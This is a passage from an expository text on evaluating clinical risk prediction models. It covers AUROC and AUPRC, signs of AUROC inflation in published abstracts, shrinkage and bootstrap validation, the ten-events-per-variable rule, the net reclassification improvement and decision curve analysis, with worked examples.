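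Continuous markers are no better. Suppose a marker triples the odds between its 16th and 84th percentiles, which are two standard deviations apart. Then σβ is ln(3)/2 = 0.549, and Austin and Steyerberg's formula gives an AUROC of 0.65 for the marker alone. Adding it to an existing model achieves even less. If the marker is unrelated to the existing predictors, and everything is normally distributed as before, the squares of the two σβ values add up, and the results are:

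| AUROC of existing model | AUROC with the marker added |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 |

*Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers* reports the same pattern in simulations of 1,040 scenarios. The gain was even smaller when the new factor was correlated with the old predictor.

Pepe and colleagues give a real example with two blood markers for pancreatic cancer, CA-19-9 and CA-125. After adjustment for CA-19-9, CA-125 had a statistically significant odds ratio of 2.54 (p = 0.002). But at a false positive rate of 5%, adding CA-125 to CA-19-9 increased the proportion of cancers detected only from 68% to 71%.

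Pepe and colleagues concluded that the ROC curve is right and that the marker is of little use for classifying people. Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, argued that the measure was at fault. She warned that choosing predictors by the c statistic could remove established risk factors from cardiovascular scores, and that the statistic can miss changes that move many patients into a higher or lower risk category. Net reclassification, a later measure, counts such moves. Cook also pointed out that even perfectly calibrated models for complex diseases have c statistics well below 1. If patients' true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a model that predicted every risk exactly would have a c statistic of only 0.83, because some patients at low risk have the event and some at high risk do not.

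The area under the ROC curve averages over all thresholds, including many that no doctor would use, so a small change in it does not rule out a useful change near the threshold that matters. Moving patients between risk categories does not prove that a new factor is useful either, since some may move the wrong way. The 3 extra cancers per 100 are easier to judge than either measure, because a doctor can weigh them against the cost of another blood test.

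### Rare events and the precision-recall curve

Many machine learning researchers think the AUROC is the wrong measure when the event is rare. For example, a hospital might have an alarm for an event that happens to 100 of 10,000 patients. If the alarm has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% at the chosen threshold, its AUROC would typically be about 0.93. It would go off for 80 patients who have the event and 990 who do not, so only 7.5% of alarms would be correct. Halving the false positive rate at the same sensitivity would raise the AUROC only to about 0.96, but it would nearly double the proportion of correct alarms, to 14%.

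The critics therefore prefer a graph of precision, the proportion of selected patients who have the event, against recall, which is another name for sensitivity. They summarise it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Analysts often estimate this area by going down the ranking and averaging the precision at each patient who had the event. For the seven patients, the precision is 1/1 at A, 2/3 at C and 3/5 at E, which gives an average of 0.756. The many patients who are easy to identify as low risk do not raise the AUPRC, and its users see this as its main advantage.

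McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is beside the point. They show that the two measures can be written in nearly the same way:

AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − event rate) × average of F(t)/P(t)

Both averages are over the patients who have the event, with t as each patient's predicted risk. F(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t, and P(t) is the proportion of all patients whose predicted risk is above t. P(t) is small when the threshold is high, so dividing by it gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking.

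Among the seven patients, the model ranks two neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, putting B above C and D above E. Correcting either mistake raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83, but correcting the first raises the AUPRC to 0.87, while correcting the second raises it only to 0.81. Whether the first mistake deserves more weight depends on what the model is for. McDermott and colleagues would use the AUPRC when picking a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where only the top of the list matters. In cancer screening, the worst mistakes are missed cases far down the list, and the AUPRC gives these the least weight.

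They also prove that the AUPRC can favour groups in which the event is more common, because members of those groups fill the top of the ranking. In simulations with event rates of 5% and 1%, selecting models by AUPRC mostly improved the ranking within the higher-risk group, and in one version it worsened the ranking within the lower-risk group. Selecting by AUROC improved both. But the proof assumes perfect calibration in the lower-risk group and a very large gap in event rates, and in four real data sets the effect was mild and not always present.

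The AUPRC also depends on the event rate. If each of the four patients without the event were counted twice, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but the AUPRC would fall from 0.756 to 0.643. A lower AUPRC in one hospital than in another may therefore mean that the model ranks patients worse there, or only that the event is rarer. Van Calster and colleagues add that the AUPRC ignores true negatives, the patients whom a model correctly spares from treatment, and that it mixes ranking with usefulness. They accept that the AUROC is an incomplete measure of performance but see no grounds for calling it misleading. The published version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends reporting the AUROC with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks in patients with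 and without the event.

The critics are right that a hospital could buy the alarm because of its AUROC of 0.93 and be dismayed by 12 false alarms for every real one. The hospital could work out that ratio from the precision at the threshold it plans to use, but not from the AUPRC, which is also an average over all thresholds.

The idea that the AUPRC is better for rare events has spread partly by repetition. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that make the claim. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim.

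### Too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9

Textbooks and articles often label ranges of AUROC values. One scheme calls values from 0.8 to 0.9 "excellent" and another calls them "good", but the boundaries are nearly always round numbers. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (2023), White, Parsons and colleagues suspected that researchers were trying to reach these boundaries. They wrote a program that collected 306,888 AUROC and c-index values from PubMed abstracts. About 30% of these values were limits of confidence intervals.

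After excluding confidence limits, White and colleagues found clear jumps in the number of values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and shortfalls just below. A graph of the values should be smooth if researchers reported whatever they found. They had also left out values with only one decimal place, such as "0.8", so these did not cause the jumps. The pattern remained when they kept only the highest value from each abstract.

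A researcher whose model has an AUROC of 0.79 can raise the figure in many ways. White and colleagues list trying different cut-points for a predictor, removing patients who are difficult to fit, choosing the random split of the data that gives the best result, and rounding up. Some researchers may believe these are standard practice. Journals could produce a similar pattern by rejecting models that fall short, but the pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for impact or novelty. This suggests that researchers are more responsible for the pattern than editors, but it does not prove that they reanalysed their data. Some may just not have published models with disappointing results.

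The unexpected values number in the thousands, out of more than 200,000 estimates, but this count may understate the problem because the graph can only reveal selective analysis that stops at a round number. A researcher who tries fifty models and reports the best, at 0.86, has also inflated the result, but the graph would not show it.

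## Overfitting, shrinkage and bootstrap validation, 1983 to 2000

Even a researcher who fits a single model, chosen in advance, is likely to overestimate its performance. Psychologists knew of this problem by 1931, when S. C. Larson published an article on the accuracy a regression loses when researchers apply it to new people. Larson called the loss "shrinkage". *Measuring overfitting and mispecification in nonlinear models* (Bilger and Manning, 2011) traces the modern theory to the statistician John Copas. In *Regression, Prediction and Shrinkage* (1983), Copas proposed measuring overfitting by regressing new outcomes on a model's predictions and seeing how far the slope, known on the logit scale as the calibration slope, falls below 1.

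### Why fitted risks are too extreme

Logistic regression software normally chooses coefficients by maximum likelihood, meaning those that make the outcomes in the development data most probable. They also give the lowest total log score. In large samples each coefficient is close to right on average, with errors in either direction, so it seems odd that the predicted risks should be too extreme rather than just inaccurate.

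The reason is that errors in either direction spread the predictions out. Suppose a model has 12 predictors that are unrelated to each other, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the linear predictor across patients is then the sum of the squared coefficients. Say the squares of the true coefficients add up to 0.48, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. On average the errors add 12 × 0.1² = 0.12 to the variance:

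variance of the fitted linear predictor ≈ 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60

In new patients, the added 0.12 has nothing to do with who has the event. The patients with the highest predicted risks are partly those whose predictors happen to line up with the errors, and their true risks tend to be nearer the average. The slope of the true linear predictor on the fitted one is their covariance divided by the variance of the fitted one. The errors add nothing to the covariance on average, so it is still 0.48:

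calibration slope in new patients ≈ 0.48/0.60 = 0.80

Copas worked this out for linear regression with normally distributed predictors and argued that it carried over to models such as logistic regression. Bilger and Manning derived a large-sample version for that family of models. In small samples, maximum likelihood also tends to exaggerate the coefficients themselves, as Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020) mention in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*.

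None of this is visible in the development data, where the calibration slope of an ordinary logistic regression is always exactly 1. The fitted coefficients already give the best log score the model can achieve in those patients, so multiplying them all by 0.8 cannot improve it.

### The heuristic shrinkage factor

A calibration slope of 0.80 in new patients also gives the size of the correction, which is to multiply the linear predictor by 0.80. If the model's coefficients had already been multiplied by 0.80, its slope in those patients would be 1. The expected slope in new patients is therefore the shrinkage factor the model needed, but the analyst wants to know it before there are any new patients.

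Hans van Houwelingen and Saskia le Cessie gave a simple way to estimate it in *Predictive Value of Statistical Models* (1990):

shrinkage factor = (χ² − p)/χ²

In this formula p is not a risk but the number of predictor parameters, leaving out the constant. χ² is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the amount by which the predictors reduce the total log score. Suppose the 12-predictor model comes from 625 patients, of whom 125 had the event. Giving everyone a risk of 20% would produce a total log score of 312.7. If the model brings this down to 282.7, χ² is 2 × 30 = 60, and:

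(60 − 12)/60 = 0.80

The formula works because 12 predictors that were pure noise would have a χ² of about 12 on average. So about 12 of the 60, or one fifth, is probably noise, the same share that the errors contributed to the variance. With 30 parameters and the same χ², the factor would be only 0.50. If χ² is smaller than the number of parameters, the factor is negative, and the analyst has no good evidence that the model predicts anything.

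To apply the factor to a patient, measure each predictor from its average, and let the model's constant be −1.55. For one fairly high-risk patient the predictors add 1.50, giving a logit of −0.05 and a risk of 49%. Shrinkage reduces the 1.50 to 1.20. But if the analyst stops there, the average risk will be wrong. When most risks are well below 50%, pulling the logits together takes more from the high risks than it adds to the low ones. If the linear predictor is normally distributed, the 625 shrunken risks add up to about 120 events instead of 125. The analyst therefore keeps the shrunken coefficients fixed and re-estimates the constant, which becomes −1.50:

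−1.50 + (0.80 × 1.50) = −0.30, a risk of 43%

A low-risk patient whose predictors add −1.00 goes from 7.2% to 9.1%. Uniform shrinkage does not reorder patients, so it can only repair calibration.

Shrinkage does not always correct overfitting, because the shrinkage factor is estimated from the same sample as the coefficients. If chance makes the predictors look stronger than they are, the coefficients need more shrinkage than usual, but χ² is also larger, so the formula gives less. Van Houwelingen, quoted by Van Calster and colleagues, was surprised to find this negative correlation between the shrinkage needed and the shrinkage estimated in a small simulation. In later simulations, such as those in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025), shrinkage brought the typical calibration slope close to 1, but the slope still varied widely between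 samples.

Shrinkage also cannot correct an equation of the wrong form. Bilger and Manning fitted a model of health care spending to 6,500 records and estimated that its predictions would have to move 16.1% closer to average spending to fit new data. The wrong form accounted for 14.3 percentage points of this and overfitting for only about 2. Spending is harder to model than a yes-or-no event, so the proportions may well differ for clinical risks.

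### Ridge, lasso and Firth regression

Other methods shrink the coefficients while fitting them. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved that, for three or more averages estimated together, pulling the estimates towards a common point reduces the expected total squared error. The idea that a deliberately biased estimate could be more accurate had met resistance since then, and *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* calls the theorem "a rude shock". Van Houwelingen (2001), in *Shrinkage and Penalized Likelihood as Methods to Improve Predictive Accuracy*, tried to fit the theorem into a single framework with Copas's shrinkage, ridge regression and the lasso, the last two of which are described below.

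Ordinary logistic regression maximizes the log-likelihood ℓ(β), which is the total log score with its sign reversed. The three main alternatives maximize something slightly different:

Ridge: ℓ(β) − λ Σ βⱼ²

Lasso: ℓ(β) − λ Σ |βⱼ|

Firth: ℓ(β) + ½ ln |I(β)|

Ridge and lasso regression penalize the size of coefficients, so a larger coefficient must improve the fit by enough to outweigh the added penalty. The analyst chooses the strength of the penalty, λ, and a λ of zero gives ordinary regression. The ridge penalty squares the coefficients, so it shrinks large ones the most and hardly affects those near zero. The lasso penalty increases by the same amount for each additional unit of size, so it can drop a weak predictor by setting its coefficient to zero.

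For unrelated predictors with standard errors of 0.1, as in the example, ridge regression divides each coefficient by approximately 1 + 2λ × 0.1², and the lasso moves each one towards zero by approximately λ × 0.1², stopping at zero. The table uses a λ of 12.5 for ridge and 6 for the lasso.

| Ordinary coefficient | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |

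In this simple case, ridge regression gives the same result as uniform shrinkage by a factor of 0.80. It is more useful when predictors are correlated, because it shares the effect among them. The lasso often keeps one predictor from a correlated group and drops the others, and it may keep a different one in a slightly different sample.

Both penalties depend on the units of measurement. The Mayo model's coefficient for nodule diameter is 0.1274 per millimetre. With diameter in centimetres, the coefficient would be 1.274 and the ridge penalty on it a hundred times as large. Analysts therefore usually standardize the predictors first. They also leave the constant out of the penalty, so the average predicted risk still matches the event rate in the development data.

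λ is usually chosen by cross-validation. Van Calster and colleagues, for example, tried 251 values between 0 and 64. For each value, they fitted the model to nine tenths of the patients and calculated the log score in the remaining tenth. They repeated this for every tenth and kept the λ with the best total score. A faster method, which Frank Harrell recommends, uses the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit in the development data and subtracts a penalty for complexity. The choice of λ is unstable in small samples. *To tune or not to tune* (2021) reports that the best λ varied substantially from sample to sample even when it was chosen using every patient's true risk, which is unknown in practice.

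David Firth had a different aim in 1993, which was to remove most of the small-sample bias in the coefficients. I(β) is the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how precisely the data determine the coefficients, and |I(β)| is its determinant. For a model with only a constant, it is n × risk × (1 − risk), which is largest at a risk of 50%. Maximizing Firth's formula then gives:

risk = (events + ½)/(n + 1)

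Firth regression is useful when a predictor separates the outcomes perfectly. If all ten patients with a rare symptom had the event, ordinary regression would need an infinite coefficient to fit their observed risk of 100%, so the software fails or returns an extremely large number. With the symptom as the only predictor, Firth regression estimates their risk as 10.5/11, or 95%.

The same pull towards 50% distorts the average risk. With 5 events among 100 patients and no predictors, Firth regression gives everyone a risk of 5.5/101 = 5.4%, rather than 5%. The distortion grows with the number of parameters, because for a rare event the method adds nearly half an imaginary event for each one. In a model with 12 predictors and a constant, fitted to 1,000 patients with 30 events, the predicted risks would add up to roughly 35 rather than 30. The coefficients may be excellent, but the risks would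 be about a sixth too high on average. Keeping Firth's coefficients and re-estimating the constant corrects this, as it does after uniform shrinkage.

### What stepwise selection hides

Analysts often start with more candidate predictors than they want in the final model. In backward elimination, the software fits all of them, then repeatedly removes the least significant and refits until every remaining predictor passes a significance test. Forward selection starts with the best single predictor and adds others. *Prognosis and prognostic research* favors backward elimination, but notes that choosing predictors by significance, particularly at the conventional levels, leads to biased coefficients and optimism.

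The bias comes from the significance test. Suppose a predictor has a true coefficient of 0.15 and a standard error of 0.1. To be significant at the 5% level, its estimate has to be above 0.196, which is already higher than the true value. This will happen in about 32% of samples, and the average estimate in those samples will be 0.26. In the other 68%, the test will exclude a real predictor from the model.

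Selection also makes the model look simpler than the search that produced it. In 2005 the International Ovarian Tumor Analysis group published a model with 12 predictors, developed on 754 patients, 191 of whom had a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues explain that the group had considered more than 40 predictors, some of which needed several parameters, making 52 parameters in total. The number of events per variable was therefore 191/52, or 3.7, rather than the 191/12, or about 16, obtained by counting only the predictors in the final model.

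The heuristic factor goes wrong in the same way if the analyst counts only the predictors that remain after selection. Suppose that 40 candidates together have a χ² of 80, and selection leaves 8 of them with a χ² of 60. Counting 8 parameters gives a factor of 52/60 = 0.87, while the full set gives 40/80 = 0.50. The second figure is safer, because some of the 8 were probably selected by chance. The count should also include cut-points, curves and interactions that the analyst tried and abandoned, but readers can't tell from the published equation how many there were.

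### Bootstrap optimism correction

An analyst who cannot write down a formula for the effect of all this searching can still imitate it. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, treats the development data as if they were the whole population and draws new samples from them. Harrell, Kerry Lee and Daniel Mark explained its use for medical models in a tutorial in 1996. For the AUROC the steps are:

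1. Develop the model on all the patients and calculate its AUROC in the same patients. This is the apparent AUROC.
2. Draw a sample of the same size from these patients, with replacement. Some patients will appear twice or more, and about 37% will not appear.
3. Develop a new model on this sample, repeating every step used for the original.
4. Calculate the new model's AUROC in its own sample and in the original patients. The difference is one estimate of the optimism.
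5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least a few hundred times and average the differences.
6. Subtract the average from the apparent AUROC.

Suppose the 12-predictor model has an apparent AUROC of 0.71. The table illustrates the arithmetic with four invented resamples, and its last column gives the calibration slope of each new model in the original patients.

| Resample | AUROC in resample | AUROC in original patients | Difference | Slope |
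|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

The average difference is 0.04, so the corrected AUROC is 0.71 − 0.04 = 0.67. This is an estimate for the original model, which the analyst keeps. The resampled models are no longer needed. The analyst can multiply the original coefficients by the average slope, 0.83, instead of the heuristic factor, and re-estimate the constant.

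Analysts most easily go wrong at step 3. With 200 patients, half of whom had the event, and 100 candidate predictors that are all random noise, about five predictors will be significant at the 5% level. A model with those five will typically have an apparent AUROC of about 0.70. If the analyst bootstraps only the five-predictor model, the corrected AUROC will be about 0.67, although the true value is 0.50. The correction is too small because every resample starts with five predictors already selected using the original patients' data. If the analyst repeats the selection from all 100 candidates in every resample, the corrected AUROC falls to roughly 0.55.

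The same goes for choosing λ, filling in missing values and picking cut-points. If an analyst made a decision by looking at a graph, repeating it in 500 bootstrap samples is impractical, so the bootstrap doesn't correct for the optimism from that step.

*Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) proves that even a complete bootstrap can converge to the wrong slope when there are many predictors relative to the number of patients. If no predictor has any effect, the true slope is 0, but the bootstrap gives about ½. The variance argument from the start of this section explains why. The original coefficients are pure noise, and resampling adds about the same amount of noise again. The original noise is counted as signal in the bootstrap because the patterns it produced are present in the original patients, so about half of the total variance looks genuine.

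### Splitting the data

Holding back a random sample of patients to test the model wastes data in both fitting and testing, although many researchers prefer this method and it is easy to explain. If the analyst fits the 12-predictor model to half of the 625 patients, the expected signal in χ² falls from 48 to 24, while the noise remains about 12. The expected calibration slope then falls from 0.80 to 24/36 = 0.67, so the model is worse. The test is also imprecise, because with about 62 events in the other half, the standard error of the AUROC is 0.04. If the estimated AUROC is 0.67, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.75.

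The ovarian tumour group had held back 312 patients to test the model, 75 of them with malignant tumours. The slope in these patients was 1.09, although 52 parameters and data-driven selection would normally produce a slope well below 1. The heuristic method gave a shrinkage factor of 0.89, which would have moved the slope further from 1, to 1.22. Van Calster and colleagues point out that chance can have a large effect in a test this small. The test therefore could not reliably show whether the model needed shrinking.

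Cross-validation makes better use of the data. The analyst divides the patients into, say, ten parts, develops a model on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set. Every patient contributes to the test, and each model uses 90% of the data. With fewer parts, each model is developed on less data, so the result is too pessimistic. In Bilger and Manning's spending data, the estimated shrinkage due to overfitting was 1.3% with ten parts and 2.4% with two. In a subsample of 1,625 records, it was 4.9% with ten parts and 8.3% with two.

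*Internal validation of predictive models* (Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues, 2001) compared these methods for logistic regression. It found split samples inefficient and recommended the bootstrap, which gave stable estimates with little bias. Ten-fold cross-validation also did well but was not suitable for every performance measure. One likely difficulty is that a tenth of the 625 patients would contain only 12 or 13 events, too few for a stable AUROC estimate. *Events per variable (EPV) and the relative performance of different strategies* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2017) also found split samples inefficient and preferred the bootstrap.

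### Where the ten-events rule came from

Most researchers in the 1990s wanted a simpler rule for how many patients were enough, and they adopted ten events per variable. Harrell and colleagues had recommended the equivalent of 10 to 20 on theoretical grounds in 1985, but the usual citation is Peduzzi, Concato and colleagues (1996), *A Simulation Study of the Number of Events per Variable*.

Peduzzi and colleagues used data from a US Department of Veterans Affairs trial of coronary artery surgery, which enrolled patients with stable angina between 1972 and 1974. Of 673 patients with complete records, 252 died within ten years. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with seven predictors, such as diabetes, high blood pressure and the number of diseased arteries, and treated its coefficients as the true values. They then fixed the number of deaths at 14, 35, 70, 105, 140 or 175, which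 gave 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 events per variable. At each setting, they drew 500 samples of 673 patients with replacement and refitted the model to each sample.

At ten or more events per variable they found no major problems. The average coefficient was within about 10% of its true value, and 90% confidence intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. At two events per variable, the coefficient for diseased arteries was 40% too large on average, and the software failed to find a solution in 123 of the 500 samples. The chance of detecting a real effect also fell sharply when there were fewer than ten events per variable. But ten was not a sharp cutoff, since even at 25 events per variable the estimates for two of the seven predictors were off by more than 100% in over a fifth of samples.

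The simulation was about coefficients. Peduzzi and colleagues did not calculate a predicted risk for a single new patient, so they could not say whether the models were well calibrated. Their figures do allow a rough calculation. The seven predictors had a χ² of 56.7 in the full data, and since the full model is the truth in this simulation, all of that counts as signal. With the number of patients fixed, the signal falls roughly in proportion to deaths × survivors, while the noise stays at about 7. For 70 deaths:

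signal ≈ 56.7 × (70 × 603)/(252 × 421) = 22.6

expected slope ≈ 22.6/(22.6 + 7) = 0.76

| Events per variable | Deaths | Samples with a solution | Expected calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 377 of 500 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 35 | 497 of 500 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 70 | 500 of 500 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 175 | 500 of 500 | 0.87 |

The approximation is poor in the top row. In the third row, where the coefficients seemed acceptable, the predicted risks would still have been noticeably too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated example from 2016. They fitted a model with four predictors to 100 patients, of whom 56 had the event and 44 did not. The model was overfitted even though it had 11 events per variable, calculated by convention from the smaller group.

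The design also could not show whether the ratio matters or just the number of deaths, because there were always seven predictors and ten events per variable therefore always meant 70 deaths. Peduzzi and colleagues acknowledged that the total number of events might matter too, and that they had used data from only one trial, with no continuous predictors or interactions. The companion study of survival models, *Importance of events per independent variable in proportional hazards regression analysis* (1995), used the same 673 patients and the same seven predictors, so it provides little independent support.

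*Relaxing the rule of ten events per variable* (2007) says the rule rests on two simulation studies and finds it too strict in some circumstances. In a larger set of simulations, coefficients and confidence intervals were often acceptable with fewer than ten events per variable, and other features of the data mattered at least as much as the ratio. For predicted risks, one such feature is the strength of the predictors. Two models with 12 parameters and 125 events both satisfy the rule, but if one has a χ² of 60 and the other 240, the first needs a shrinkage factor of 0.80 and the second needs less shrinkage, with a factor of 0.95. Later sample-size formulas therefore start from the amount of shrinkage an analyst will accept.

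## From accuracy to decisions, 2006 to 2025

After correcting a model's AUROC for optimism, an analyst still has to decide whether a rise from 0.76 to 0.77 is worth having. Heart researchers faced this question in the mid-2000s because they kept finding blood markers that predicted disease but hardly moved the AUROC. In *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker*, Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues (2008) cite one study in which a score made of biomarkers raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.77. In another, adding family history and C-reactive protein to a model for women raised it from 0.805 to 0.808, yet about 30% of the women changed risk category.

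Some researchers took all movement between risk categories as evidence that the new predictors were useful. Pencina and colleagues thought this too generous. If 100 people move from the 10–20% category to the one above 20%, and 25 of them have the event, the new model has placed 25 people better and 75 worse. Pencina and colleagues therefore proposed counting the moves separately for people who have the event and people who do not.

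### The net reclassification improvement

A good new marker should move people who have the event up and everyone else down. The net reclassification improvement (NRI) adds the two tendencies together:

NRI = [P(up | event) − P(down | event)] + [P(down | no event) − P(up | no event)]

P(up | event) is the proportion of people with the event whom the new model puts in a higher risk category than the old one, and the other terms are defined the same way. Pencina and colleagues tried the measure on 3,264 Framingham participants, comparing a coronary heart disease model that included HDL cholesterol with one that did not. The categories were ten-year risks below 6%, from 6% to 20%, and above 20%.

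| Participants | Moved up | Moved down | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 with the event | 29 | 7 | 22/183 = 0.120 |
| 3,081 without it | 173 | 174 | 1/3,081 = 0.0003 |

The NRI was therefore about 0.12 (p < 0.001), but the AUROC had risen only from 0.762 to 0.774 (p = 0.092). Understandably, researchers with a new marker liked the NRI. By 2013, about 800 papers had used the term and cited the original article, according to *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments* (Kerr, Wang and colleagues, 2013).

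But the regression had already shown that HDL cholesterol predicts heart disease, since its coefficient was highly significant. The NRI was supposed to show how much HDL cholesterol improves prediction, and a value of 0.12 is hard to interpret. Researchers often read it as the proportion of patients whom the new model classifies better, but Kerr and colleagues point out that the NRI is not a proportion and has a maximum of 2. In this example, the new model classified a net 23 of 3,264 people better, or 0.7%.

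The sum can also hide worse classification of people without the event. Kerr and colleagues added a calcium score from a heart scan to the usual risk factors, using data from 5,878 participants in a study of atherosclerosis. With a single cut-off at a five-year risk of 10%, the NRI was 0.164, made up of 0.191 for people with the event and −0.027 for people without it. Only 3.6% of participants had the event, so among 10,000 people the new model would put about 69 more of those with the event above the cut-off, along with about 260 more of those without it. Adding the two proportions gives each person with the event 27 times the weight of a person without it, only because there were 27 times as many people without the event.

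### Improvement from nothing

In 2011 Pencina and colleagues introduced a version without categories, in which any rise in predicted risk counts as a move up, however small. It has a much worse fault. Suppose an old model correctly gives 1,000 patients a risk of 10% and another 1,000 a risk of 50%. A "new" model changes these figures to 9% and 51%. Of the 600 patients with the event, 500 move up and 100 move down. Of the 1,400 without it, 900 move down and 500 move up:

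NRI = 400/600 + 400/1,400 = 0.95

The new model adds no information, and its risks are slightly wrong, whereas the old model's were right. The AUROC is unchanged and the Brier score gets very slightly worse. For comparison, Kerr and colleagues discuss a hypothetical marker that Pencina's group had described as strong, with a category-free NRI of 0.622. The NRI was the same whether the model it was added to had an AUROC of 0.5, where the marker would help a lot, or 0.99, where it could hardly help.

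Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, found the same problem in simulations and in cancer data. Poorly calibrated models could look better than well-calibrated ones, and even the model that had generated the simulated data could appear to improve without any new measurement. The integrated discrimination improvement, which Pencina and colleagues had proposed alongside the NRI, also has this fault. It measures the change in the gap between the average predicted risks of people with and without the event, and a model can widen that gap just by predicting risks that are too extreme.

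This can happen even when the analyst does not cheat. Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, showed that the NRI is likely to show an improvement from adding a marker with no predictive information, even when the analyst tests the models on a large set of new patients. Overfitting probably explains this, because it makes predicted risks too extreme, much like the change from 10% and 50% to 9% and 51%. A large test set only makes the estimate of this spurious improvement more precise. Pepe and colleagues add that miscalibration cannot produce large gains in the ROC measures, the Brier score or net benefit, which is described below.

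In the NRI's defense, Pencina and colleagues had said from the start that the AUROC should remain the first criterion, that the choice of categories was somewhat arbitrary and that analysts must also check calibration. Cook (2018) warns in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* that the category-free version may mislead, but she keeps the reclassification table, provided that its cut-points are ones doctors use or the overall event rate. Clinical cut-points at least stop tiny changes in predicted risk from counting. Pencina's group also proposed a weighted NRI in 2011, in which the analyst specifies the benefit of identifying a person with the event and of sparing a person without it. This answers the objection about arbitrary weights, but Kerr and colleagues showed that, with two categories, the weighted NRI is the same as the change in net benefit, a measure other researchers had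 introduced in 2006.

### What a threshold implies

Net benefit starts from the decision threshold. Suppose that treating a patient who has the event does an amount of good B, and treating a patient who does not have it does an amount of harm C. Treating someone whose risk is t then does good of t × B on average and harm of (1 − t) × C. At the threshold the doctor is undecided, so the two must be equal:

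t × B = (1 − t) × C, and therefore C/B = t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, C/B is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, so a doctor who treats at that threshold implicitly accepts up to nine false positives for each true positive. At 20% the limit is four, and at 50% it is one.

*Decision curve analysis*, which Vickers and Elkin (2006) wrote to introduce the method, uses this ratio to put false positives on the same scale as true positives. For n patients:

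net benefit = (true positives/n) − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea of subtracting losses from profits in this way to the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who proposed it in 1884 in response to Finley's tornado forecasts. Vickers and Elkin added a way to derive the loss from the threshold, so an analyst needs only the predicted risks and the outcomes.

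Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the event, and a threshold of 10%. A model selects 300 patients, 80 with the event and 220 without:

80/1,000 − (220/1,000 × 1/9) = 0.080 − 0.024 = 0.056

This is as good as finding 56 of the patients with the event and treating nobody else. Treating everyone would give 100/1,000 − (900/1,000 × 1/9) = 0, and treating nobody always gives 0.

The result can also be stated as treatments avoided, which makes more sense where doctors currently treat everyone. Per 1,000 patients, using the model avoids treating 680 without the event but misses 20 with it. If one missed event counts as much as nine unnecessary treatments, the 20 missed events offset 180 of the treatments avoided, so the net gain is equivalent to 500 fewer unnecessary treatments with no missed events.

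The same arithmetic shows that the calcium score helped. At a threshold of 10%, 69 additional true positives and 260 additional false positives per 10,000 people come to 69 − 260/9, or about 40 net true positives per 10,000 people. However, the model's developers measured this in the data used for fitting, which tends to overstate the improvement. The NRI had the right sign, but it gave false positives a third of the weight that the threshold implied. With one cut-off, the unweighted NRI agrees with net benefit only if the cut-off equals the event rate, which is a good reason for Cook's recommendations to include the option of setting it there.

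### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with lines for treating everyone and treating nobody. Here are four points on the curve for the model above, with invented figures for the other thresholds. Net benefit is in true positives per 1,000 patients.

| Threshold | Patients selected | With the event | Net benefit of model | Net benefit of treating everyone |
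|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 747 | 97 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| 5% | 480 | 92 | 71.6 | 52.6 |
| 10% | 300 | 80 | 55.6 | 0 |
| 20% | 130 | 55 | 36.3 | −125 |

The model is the best choice at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%. At 1% it is slightly worse than treating everyone, because it leaves 253 patients untreated, 3 of whom (1.2%) have the event. That rate is above the threshold, so as a group these patients should have been treated. This kind of harm comes from miscalibration, and Van Calster and colleagues proved in 2016 that it cannot happen if the proportion of events matches the predicted risk at every level of risk.

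Decision curves are now very common. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* reports more than 3,400 PubMed results for the phrase in 2022. They are also widely misunderstood. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recall speakers who showed a decision curve at a meeting and then admitted they did not understand it.

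Doctors have to choose the threshold on medical grounds, not by looking for the highest net benefit, and then compare the strategies at that threshold. Net benefit in the table is twice as high at 5% as at 20% only because a false positive carries less weight at 5%. Net benefit cannot exceed the event rate, which is 0.1 here, so even a small value such as 0.056 is more than half of what a perfect model would achieve. The curve is meant for deciding whether a model should be used at all, not for use with an individual patient.

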